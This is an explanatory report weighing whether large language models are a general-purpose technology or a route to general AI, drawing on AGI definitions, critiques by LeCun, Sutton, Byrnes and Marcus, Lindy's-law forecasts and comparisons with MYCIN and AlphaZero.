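# Are Large Language Models a General-Purpose Technology or a Route to General AI? The Evidence on Generality, Long Tasks and Economic Effects

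## The two claims and what they mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. People use them to write, translate, program and answer questions, and increasingly to carry out whole pieces of work on a computer.

Economists, computer scientists and AI companies disagree about where LLMs will lead. Some say LLMs are a general-purpose technology like electricity, useful almost everywhere but slow to change the economy because firms have to reorganise around it. Others say LLMs are a route to general AI because they are the first AI systems with broad ability and some competence at long tasks. General AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. Both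 claims could be true, since the first is about the economy and the second is about capability.

### How developers build an LLM and turn it into an agent

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. The developer collects an enormous body of text and code and feeds it to a network with billions of adjustable numbers. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. Training software then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually follows. The penalty is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.22 for a probability of 0.8. The software adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats the process over trillions of words.

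Predicting text can require knowledge of its subject, even though nothing in that procedure specifies arithmetic or law. For example, the last line of a worked chemistry problem is hard to predict without some chemistry. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes this argument to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He even calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that has mastered it gains a much broader capacity.

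After this stage, a network continues text but does not reliably answer requests. If someone asks for a recipe, it may write more requests, as though extending a page from a forum. Developers therefore train it on sample conversations in which the assistant does what the user asked. They also have people choose the better of two answers, and train the model towards the kind people prefer. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) credit such methods with making models better at recognising what a user wants.

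The next stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, replaces human judges with automatic marking where possible. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program with automatic tests. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more probable and the steps in failed ones less probable. Because this rewards success rather than resemblance to human writing, it can in principle take a model beyond the examples it started from. It is easiest to apply where a machine can readily recognise a right answer, which is not the case for much ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, lists the research behind the model as pre-training (the text-prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers and users intend).

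On its own, an LLM only outputs text. Programmers turn it into an agent by connecting it to ordinary software, often called a harness, that treats some of the text as commands. The model outputs a command to open a web page or run a program, the harness executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs the next command. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Eloundou and colleagues observed in 2023 that GPT-4 cannot tell the time by itself, but that it is easy to give it access to a clock.

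The harness can greatly affect a system's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that puts a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its internal reasoning between requests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, recommend testing the whole system, tools included. They admit this has the awkward consequence that adding a tool can make a system count as more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Still, people use whole systems rather than bare networks, so it is more useful to ask about LLM-style systems, meaning those with an LLM at the core, whatever tools, images or memory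 developers have added.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology. Such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps getting better and so cheaper to use, and makes it easier to invent other products and processes. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) applies these criteria to electricity and information technology in the United States.

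They date the arrival of electricity to 1894, around the opening of the first hydro-electric plant at Niagara Falls. At the turn of the century, many textile mills replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old shafts to drive the looms. Productivity growth fell in the early years and picked up only after 1915, once smaller secondary motors and central power grids had spread. Household appliances that made electricity worth its cost to most families appeared in the same years, and by 1929 nearly 70% of households had electricity. The price of information technology fell at least a hundred times faster than that of electricity, but information technology spread less evenly across industries.

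Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge that most technologies have each of the three features to some degree, so calling a technology general-purpose means that it has them to a high degree. The criteria don't require intelligence. An electric motor meets them, even though it can't do any task until someone designs a machine around it. Eloundou and colleagues judged in 2023 that LLMs have the traits of a general-purpose technology. Researchers can now begin to test that judgement with data on adoption and productivity.

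### What counts as general AI

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. According to Burnell and colleagues, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's use. Many definitions have appeared since, and two recent ones lead to opposite conclusions about whether much the same technology counts as AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas based on a standard psychological model of human abilities, weights each at 10%, and adapts the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the areas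 have equal weight, a system that cannot store new long-term memories can score at most 90%.

By contrast, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that machines already have general intelligence. They too use the individual human as the standard. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they require breadth across many fields and depth within them, but not perfection or universal mastery, which no person has. They grade the evidence in tiers, from passable conversation through expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, to revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that current models meet the conversational and expert tiers, and that few humans ever reach the last.

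A missing ability lowers the total in the ten-part score, whereas Chen and colleagues accept that a system can lack an ability and still have general intelligence. They write, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that "there is no 'bright line' test for its presence". Their approach is a fair way to decide whether a system deserves to be called intelligent, but it is less useful for deciding whether the system can do the full range of people's work, because a gap in one ability can rule out whole jobs. An assistant that retained nothing from one month to the next might win an olympiad medal and still be unable to run a building project. The 57% figure is also old. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better inside an agent harness, particularly on memory, though he doubted that it would reach 100% in every area.

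Other critics object to judging by performance at all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmark scores show competence on known kinds of problem, whereas the early definitions demanded reliable competence in new situations. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, goes further. He points out that a large enough look-up table could in principle give every right answer, and nobody would call it intelligent. His point bears more on whether LLMs have minds like ours than on what work they can do. The objection about new situations bears on both, since much real work is new in some respect.

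OpenAI's charter defines AGI by an economic standard, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the family based on task performance. It could not be settled under the economic family because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. The scoring was one author's own, so the exercise illustrates how the answer can depend on the definition but does not measure how often that happens.

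These differences led to public argument in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the start of "the AGI era" and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. ARC Prize, whose test had produced one of the most striking scores, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

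### Three senses of "general"

How well a system performs is separate from how many kinds of task it can do. A pocket calculator does only arithmetic, at a superhuman level, whereas the first LLMs could already attempt many kinds of task when they could barely write coherent text. People also mean different things by breadth.

Sometimes they mean that one learning algorithm works on many problems, though it must be trained separately for each. In its 2015 Atari research, for example, DeepMind used the same method to learn dozens of video games, but each game needed its own network.

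LLMs brought another kind of generality, in which a single trained model does many tasks without retraining. Eloundou and colleagues list translation, classification, creative writing and code generation as tasks that used to need separate models, each built by specialist engineers with specialist data. In arguments about LLMs, "generality" usually has this meaning unless it is qualified.

The most demanding sense is learning a new task while doing it. The book that adopted Legg's phrase as its title already required AGI systems to learn to solve problems they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". ARC-AGI-3 tests for this, and Astra did well, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But Astra's learning took place within a single session in an artificial environment. A new employee also remembers lessons from one month to the next, which is closer to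 the long-term storage on which GPT-5 scored zero. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that a model can learn within a session, but weak evidence that it can learn a job over time as an employee does.

### Many steps and long hours

Claims about "long tasks" often conflate the number of steps a task requires with the time a person needs to do it. Filling in an online form may take only five minutes but require sixty clicks, each dependent on the last. A mathematician may need a month to find a proof that fits on one page. ARC Prize counts actions, which is close to counting steps. A time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks, is based on how long a skilled person would need, regardless of how many steps the AI takes or how long it runs.

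The hours a person needs can also be a misleading measure of a task's length. Translating five hundred unrelated letters would take one translator months, but five hundred copies of a model could each translate one, and none would have a long task. A long-horizon task, strictly defined, has many steps that depend on each other, so it cannot be split into short independent pieces. Work can also be difficult because it is spread over a long period. Todd's example of work that AI could not yet manage in early 2026 was organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, which might take only a few hours of attention, but over weeks in which prices change and people fail to turn up.

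### Why both claims can be true

*GPTs are GPTs* makes a version of each claim. It argues that LLMs are general-purpose technologies whose full effect depends on slow and costly reorganisation. It also says that, at the limit, the trends in LLMs suggest a world where they may be able to do any task people typically do at a computer. These claims are compatible because a machine might be able to do a job years before employers trust it, regulators allow it or anyone reorganises the surrounding work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions.

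With recursive self-improvement, AI might not follow electricity's slow timetable. AI would do the research that produces better AI, which would then do that research faster. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) identifies this possibility as the dividing line between those who expect superintelligence and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that AI is a "normal technology". He notes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into more advanced machines. Using AI as a research assistant is not yet recursive self-improvement. As a rough test, Todd suggests that AI has taken over the research when a laboratory's progress would slow down more if it stopped using its AI than if it fired its human researchers.

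Separating capability from economic effect gives four possible outcomes, each with its own telltale evidence.

| | Economic effects unfold over decades | Economic effects arrive within years |
|---|---|---|
| **LLMs are a route to general AI** | New models close the remaining gaps in memory, unfamiliar tasks and long unsupervised work, while productivity and employment change at the pace of earlier technologies | The gaps close, research advances come faster as AI does more of the research, and economic growth leaves its long-run rate |
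| **LLMs are not a route to general AI** | The same gaps persist through several generations of better-trained models, and firms gain by redesigning work around a tool that people supervise | Output or employment shifts sharply in a few fields, such as software or science, while the same systems still fail at most other jobs |

Each outcome has a serious case behind it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects general AI with gradual effects. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese article on the September announcements, reports his view that AGI will blend smoothly into existing growth, so that nobody will find the turning point even in hindsight. Todd thinks that true general AI would act more like an expansion of the workforce than like a tool, and could push growth well above its usual 2% a year. Quattrociocchi and colleagues see powerful tools without general intelligence and cite estimates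 of modest economic gains. Todd also allows that AI could be superb at scientific research and transform society without being able to do most other jobs.

Some of the most quoted evidence is of little help in distinguishing between these four outcomes. Weak productivity figures a few years after a technology appears are compatible with all of them, since electricity took two decades to raise measured productivity. A very high score on a single test is also compatible with all four. Trends across several generations of models are more useful evidence, especially trends in abilities that earlier models lacked.

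The word "route" is also ambiguous. LLM-style systems might themselves develop into general AI, or they might fall short of it but do enough research to help invent another kind of system that gets there. Persistent gaps in LLMs' abilities would be strong evidence against the direct route, but they would be evidence against the indirect route only if AI research required the missing abilities.

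## Arguments from theory on whether language models can become general AI

Nobody can yet deduce from a network's design and training which tasks it will master. Theoretical arguments about LLMs therefore rest on what the training rewards, on comparisons with brains, and on guesses about which missing abilities matter. These arguments can show where to look for a limit but seldom prove that one exists.

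### The case for, premise by premise

The argument in favour is that predicting text can require knowledge of its subject. People write about almost everything, so a network that predicts all of it well needs many skills. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with a founder of reinforcement learning, Patel argues that emulating trillions of words requires a model of the world. Sutton disagrees. He thinks LLMs mimic people who have such a model, and can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

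That distinction is less sharp than Sutton makes it, because text also records events. In a lab report the result follows the method, and on a programming forum the error message follows the code, so predicting those lines means predicting what happened. But people seldom write down how they can tell that a client is losing patience, so this argument is weaker for skills of that kind.

The next premise is that more computing power has kept yielding more ability. Researchers often describe the improvement in prediction with a curve of the form L = L₀ + kC⁻ᵇ. Here L is the average penalty, C is the computing power used in training, and L₀ is the part of the penalty that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. The constants k and b come from fitting the curve to data. If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would remove about 11% of the removable penalty, and a hundred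 times would remove about 21%. The gains are steady, but each one requires multiplying the computing power. The curve doesn't predict which abilities will come with a lower penalty. New abilities have kept appearing so far, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

Sutton thinks the supply of text will limit LLMs. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods that scale with computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and many people have cited it as a reason to build bigger LLMs. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, he calls LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They were trained on the internet at enormous scale, but the internet is finite, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

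Reinforcement learning is supposed to get round this limit by having the system generate its own data as it attempts tasks, but it can only reinforce successes that occur. If a model has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. If its chance is one in a billion, all thousand attempts will almost certainly fail, and training will have no success to reinforce. Patel sees text prediction as a good starting point because it makes the first successes likely enough to learn from.

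Sutton's objection is more about research habits than about what LLMs can do. He grants that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but says that in practice it always has been, because researchers get locked into it.

Even if all of these premises are true, general AI follows only if nearly all intellectual work either leaves enough trace in text for a model to learn from or allows practice with reliable feedback. The main objections give different reasons to doubt this last premise.

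### Grounding in the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that is building an alternative to LLMs. In a May 2025 interview transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered them a dead end in July 2026. He concedes that LLMs are useful. In *AI for the Real World*, a 2026 interview that Gamble conducted for an investor in AMI Labs, he said there was a market for today's models but that they would "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information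 about the real world is much harder to predict.

LeCun thinks the missing piece is a world model, a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A machine with a world model can plan by imagining different actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result. LeCun says almost all current agents are ineffective and possibly dangerous because they can't predict the outcomes of their actions.

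He supports this with a calculation set out in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026). An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion word fragments of about three bytes each, or somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as the largest models have from text.

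The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas text is experience that writers have already condensed. People who are blind from birth grow up with ordinary intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes. But they have touch, hearing and bodies that act on things, so their case doesn't rule out LeCun's broader point that acting in the world teaches something that reading doesn't.

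At Davos in January, he also argued that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, yet there are no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere (Fortune, 2026). This is good evidence of a gap in physical skill, but weaker evidence about general AI in the sense of intellectual work, much of which people do at a desk. The argument matters most for work such as engineering or experimental science, which requires judging how real objects will behave.

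Researchers are trying to close the gap in several ways. Developers train LLM-style systems on images and video as well as text. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in a study posted on October 29, 2026, that a small model trained on well-chosen data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. If the result holds up, making a model larger does little to make up for lacking the right data, but representing the world well still falls short of being able to do a wide range of work in it. A DeepMind paper by Tom Zahavy, which 杨 also describes, proposes letting AI systems run simulations in virtual environments to build physical intuition before they derive a formula or write code.

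LeCun's literal claim is that training on text alone will never be enough for general AI. He may well be right that a system that learns only from text cannot get there, even in principle. If a system also learns from images, simulators and the results of its own actions, the remaining gap looks like a matter of degree, though it may be large.

### Learning on the job

An LLM's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed after release. When a conversation ends, the model keeps nothing from it unless the surrounding software saves notes. Sutton thinks the most obvious thing missing is continual learning, the ability to keep improving through use. He thinks it is absurd to expect a PhD's expertise from a system that has stopped learning.

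Sutton's argument rests on what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds, so every mind has to rely on approximations. Approximations that suit one workplace will fail in another, so a system has to keep adjusting to its surroundings. Sutton and Javed don't think exercises generated by software can replace this continual adjustment. When their interviewer at Sequoia Capital pointed out that newer self-driving companies train largely in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator against the road, a job he wants the agent to do itself.

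The obvious remedy is to keep training the network while it works, but doing this naively causes catastrophic forgetting, in which changing the weights to fit a new example damages what they had stored. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" and proposes two changes. The first is to give every weight wᵢ its own learned step size αᵢ, which determines how far that weight moves. The update becomes wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope of the penalty for that weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, which would protect old knowledge, while a few weights would change quickly. The second is to keep adding units with random weights, so that the network doesn't run out of material for new concepts. Javed says these methods could apply to LLMs, but developers would have to train a new model with them from scratch.

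Forgetting may be less of an obstacle than it was. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that older experiments mostly trained small networks on many tasks in a row. Larger networks forget less, as do networks already trained on a lot of data. LLMs go through several different stages of training, which couldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Success on the field's standard tests was also never very informative. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) argues that researchers had concentrated on teaching networks to recognise new categories without forgetting old ones, and that current methods often fail on other kinds of problem.

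LLMs are still bad at cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier to learn. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns a new one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. An LLM can often learn a task from material placed in its input, but no general method exists for carrying that knowledge into later work. Researchers have tried having the model write notes, retrieving old documents, compressing the network's record of what it has read, and training the model to behave as if the material were still in its input. Each method helps, but a model can't read unlimited notes or retrain on every conversation. The same essay leaves open whether combining these methods would be enough, with cost as the main obstacle, or whether the sharp division between short-term input and long-term weights must be removed.

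Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI built on brain-like principles, thinks notes can't make up for an LLM's fixed weights, because storing information is different from building new concepts. In his thought experiment, an LLM trained only on text from before the invention of linear algebra reads a textbook on the subject, with its weights fixed. He predicts that it could not extend the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and a network has a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another before it must output its next word. It can write down its reasoning, but it has to make sense of those notes with the same weights. A person who spends months on the textbook changes as she reads, so pages that were once gibberish become easy.

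Others reply that a model could learn, through reinforcement learning, to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly. Long written reasoning already lets models solve problems that they can't solve in a single pass. According to Byrnes, nobody has run the experiment, so the disagreement is unresolved. If his argument is right, the gap is a limit in principle on any system with fixed weights, but not on language models as such, because developers can keep updating a model's weights after training it to predict text. The coding company Cursor already updates its autocomplete model with data from many users, though Javed considers this an inefficient way to teach one person's copy something specific.

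How much this limits the work AI can do depends on the job. A model that has already learned most of what people have written has less left to learn than a new graduate. It is least suited to jobs that require knowledge that is private, recent or not yet discovered.

### Learning from few examples

Data efficiency, or how much experience a system needs to learn, is a separate issue from whether it keeps learning (continual learning). LLMs look very data-inefficient. LeCun notes that a person would take thousands of years to read an LLM's training text, while a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. The brain's way of learning seems to get more out of each example.

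Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, takes the human cortex as proof that a better algorithm exists. The cortex has roughly 100 million similar repeating units, and he argues that it starts out essentially random and learns almost everything. The genome is too small to specify much more than a learning method. Yet the same design let humans invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which it evolved for. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level AI that uses a comparable method. He admits that nobody knows how the cortex works, so he can argue that such a method exists but cannot describe it. His argument also does not cover what other methods can achieve with more data.

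Comparing a child with an LLM in training is a little unfair to the LLM, because a developer pays for the training once and can then copy the result any number of times. For a worker, the relevant question is how many examples an already trained model needs to learn something new. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that LLM-style systems can learn from little experience, though this evidence covers only single sessions. Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complained in a 2026 talk that researchers discuss how smart agents are but not how much they learn, and he is developing benchmarks to measure their learning.

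The difference in data efficiency between language models and people is one of degree, and developers can often make up for it by spending more. A model can attempt a programming exercise a million times overnight, but not a clinical trial or a company merger. A simulator accurate enough to replace the real thing would already contain much of what the model needed to learn. The gap should therefore matter least in software and mathematics, and most where each attempt is slow, expensive or unrepeatable.

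### Planning at several levels

Sutton wants a single system that can plan at all the levels a person does when travelling to another city, from choosing a flight to moving the muscles that lift a suitcase. A basic obstacle, in his view, is that AI has hardly any examples of systems that learn a model of their world and then plan with it. Planning works in Go and formal mathematics because programmers can supply rules that specify exactly what each move will do. DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of each game, but it planned in single moves. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

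Language gives LLMs a partial answer because it already contains abstractions at every level. "Renovate the kitchen", "get three quotes" and "ring the plumber" are ready-made pieces of a plan that a model can write down, carry out and revise. Patel observes that models working on a maths problem will abandon an approach they identify as wrong and start again. Reinforcement learning gives agents practice at this across many steps.

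However, training provides less feedback per step as tasks get longer. A pass or fail mark at the end of a task conveys at most one bit of information, whether the task took a minute or a month, and doesn't show which of a thousand decisions was the mistake. Developers can mark intermediate steps, but only if they know what a good one looks like. In 2025 Byrnes's example of what AI systems still couldn't do was founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention. He compared the systems to people who could do narrow parts of that job but needed angels to assign the tasks and keep the project on track.

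This gap seems to be one of degree where people have already named the useful steps, and researchers can track it there with timed experiments. Work that needs new abstractions runs into the same difficulty as Byrnes's linear algebra example. Fortune reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction at Davos, calling it "much harder" to come up with breakthrough conjectures than to tackle existing ones.

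### Whether these systems are still "just LLMs"

Several of these objections are aimed at a network that only predicts text, and no leading system is still just that. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, has made this change central to his case. In a February 2025 commentary listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, he argued that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI. His April 2026 article *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* gives that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but denies that scaling deserves the credit. Leaked source code showed that the program around the model includes a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, written as ordinary if-then rules. Marcus therefore considers Claude Code neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit rules, an approach he has advocated for 25 years.

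He is right that Claude Code is more than an LLM, but the leak doesn't show how much of its ability comes from the rules. To find out, someone would have to run the same program with weaker and stronger models, and the same model with simpler and more elaborate programs. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with two different harnesses suggests that the surrounding software can matter a great deal. But both harnesses used the same LLM, and if-then code alone had not produced a general programming agent before LLMs existed.

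In 2025 Sutton said that LLMs have no goal and no ground truth, because nothing in text prediction makes one reply right and another wrong. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks provides both. When Patel raised this, Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known, whereas the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned. Sutton has since become somewhat more positive about LLMs. In 2025 he described language as "a small veneer" on intelligence, but in 2026 he called LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough and put language at 20% or a quarter of intelligence. His main remaining objection is that LLMs stop learning after training.

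Under the wider definition, an LLM-style system that reached general AI with the help of video training, explicit rules and updating weights would be consistent with most of what LeCun, Marcus and Sutton have said about LLMs, and each could fairly claim that developers had added what he recommended. Byrnes could not, because *Foom & Doom 1* rules out superintelligence from LLMs, "not soon, not ever", even with images, reinforcement learning and surrounding software, though he allows that he could be wrong. In June 2026 he withdrew his earlier statement that LLMs would "plateau", but kept the prediction. He explained that LLMs might keep improving at some things while always failing at others that matter more, just as chess engines get better every year without getting any closer to running the world.

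### How long a new paradigm might take

In his May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that general AI must be far off if critics are right that it needs a new paradigm. He asks how large the missing advance would have to be. LeCun would keep deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, but not LLMs, so his approach needs an advance about as important as the transformer, the 2017 network design on which LLMs run. Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. That might take an advance as big as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010.

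Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years will probably last about another *a* years. The usual derivation assumes that we are observing the era at a random moment in its life. If the whole era lasts *L* years, the fraction already past, *a*/*L*, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The era lasts at least another *t* years if *L* is at least *a* + *t*, or equivalently if *a*/*L* is at most *a*/(*a* + *t*), which has probability *a*/(*a* + *t*).

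The chance that the era ends within t years is therefore t/(a + t), which reaches 25% when t is a third of a. That is three years for the nine-year-old transformer era and a little over five for the sixteen-year-old deep learning era. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks a new paradigm is necessary should allow a 25% chance of one within three to five years.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Applying the formula to the landmarks on Alexander's own list gives a wide range.

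| Era, counted from | Age in 2026 | 25% chance it ends within | 50% within | 75% within | Chance it ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years | 56% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 36% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years 4 months | 16 years | 48 years | 24% |
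| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years | 8% |

Someone should expect general AI soon if they think it needs only another step like written reasoning, but not if they think researchers took a wrong turn in the 1960s. Byrnes, who expects a very different learning algorithm, might belong in the bottom row. The formula doesn't show which row is right, so most of the original disagreement remains in the choice of a date.

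One historical case mildly supports the rule. In 1976, when multi-layer networks were nine years old, the rule would have given a 25% chance of a successor by 1979 and a 50% chance by 1985. Deep learning arrived in 2010. The rule gave a 21% chance of a wait that long, so the delay doesn't refute it, but anyone who had heard only the 25% figure would have been badly misled. A long wait is also possible today, since the rule gives a 25% chance that the transformer era lasts beyond 2053.

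The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People are asking when the LLM era will end because LLMs are booming, and the boom itself affects how long the era will last. Alexander argues that the boom shortens the era, since there are far more AI researchers than before and AI can increasingly help them. He thinks this outweighs the tendency for easy discoveries to come first. But he also argues that the leading labs won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works, which would lengthen the era. A rule based only on the era's age leaves out both effects.

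The early part of the estimate doesn't depend much on Lindy's law. If advances the size of the transformer arrived at random at a constant average rate of one every nine years, the chance of another would reach 25% after 2.6 years instead of three. The estimate depends much more on whether a single advance is enough. If general AI needed two such advances in succession, the same constant rate would give only an 11% chance of both within five years, and the chance would take almost nine years to reach 25%. LeCun's and Sutton's lists of what is missing are long enough to make it plausible that two or more advances are needed.

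A new method also has to be developed after someone discovers it, and five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander argues that most of that time went on scaling up, and that the computing power now exists. Javed is less optimistic that labs will use it on a new method, since the method will perform worse than LLMs at first and companies with products to sell can't easily accept that. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks getting from a new method's first impressive results to superintelligence might take as little as 0 to 30 person-years of research, leaving almost no time to prepare.

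The critics' forecasts support Alexander's conclusion better than the formula does. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that general AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. Sutton and Javed hope to have much better continual learning within a couple of years. LeCun, who is more cautious, told an audience at Brown University that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path. Founders of AI companies have reasons to be optimistic about their own approaches, but none of these critics concludes from the need for a new paradigm that general AI is many decades away.

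Alexander also argues that forecasters can extrapolate from LLMs even if LLMs eventually fail. When scaling stops working, he expects the labs to try alternatives they already have, and progress to resume from where it left off. This assumes the labs will notice the failure. If Byrnes's comparison with chess engines is right, LLMs could keep improving at everything the labs measure and sell, and nothing would prompt the labs to look for what was missing.

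## How general earlier and non-LLM systems were

The claim that LLM-style systems were the first to combine breadth with competence on long tasks can be checked against the record of other AI systems. A counterexample would be an earlier single trained model that could do many kinds of task, take on new ones without retraining, and complete long chains of dependent steps. Several non-LLM systems have done at least one of these things.

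### Experts in one field

In the 1970s, programmers built expert systems out of handwritten if-then rules. MYCIN, which diagnosed infectious diseases, kept its medical rules separate from its inference engine, the part of the program that chained rules together. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes how Bill van Melle tested whether that engine was general. Starting in 1974, he replaced the medical rules with fifteen rules based on a Pontiac service manual, and the program could then diagnose a faulty car horn.

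This led to EMYCIN, an empty version of the program that could accept rules for any field. In a sample session, a user enters a single rule, that a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees needs a large computer. The program then recommends a large computer for IBM. When the user asks about an inventory problem at Stanford, it reaches no conclusion because it has no rule about inventory. The engine was reusable, but someone had to supply the expertise for each new field.

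Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was narrower still. It searched enormous numbers of moves and scored positions using features that experts had worked out by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that adapting such programs to another problem takes a lot of human effort.

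Replacing rules with learning doesn't necessarily make a system broader. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 only predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that in a blind test in 2020, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. They achieved this partly by building knowledge of proteins into the network, which compares the sequences of related proteins and outputs the positions of atoms.

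### General methods that produced narrow models

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is a stronger candidate. It started with only the rules of a game and learned by playing against itself. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search used those estimates to choose better moves. Training then adjusted the network to match the search and the final results. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, and later played it 100 times without losing. The same method worked for shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with almost no changes to its settings. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a system could be both general and strong.

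AlphaZero's learning algorithm could be used for different games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each one. The network that beat Stockfish at chess could not play Go.

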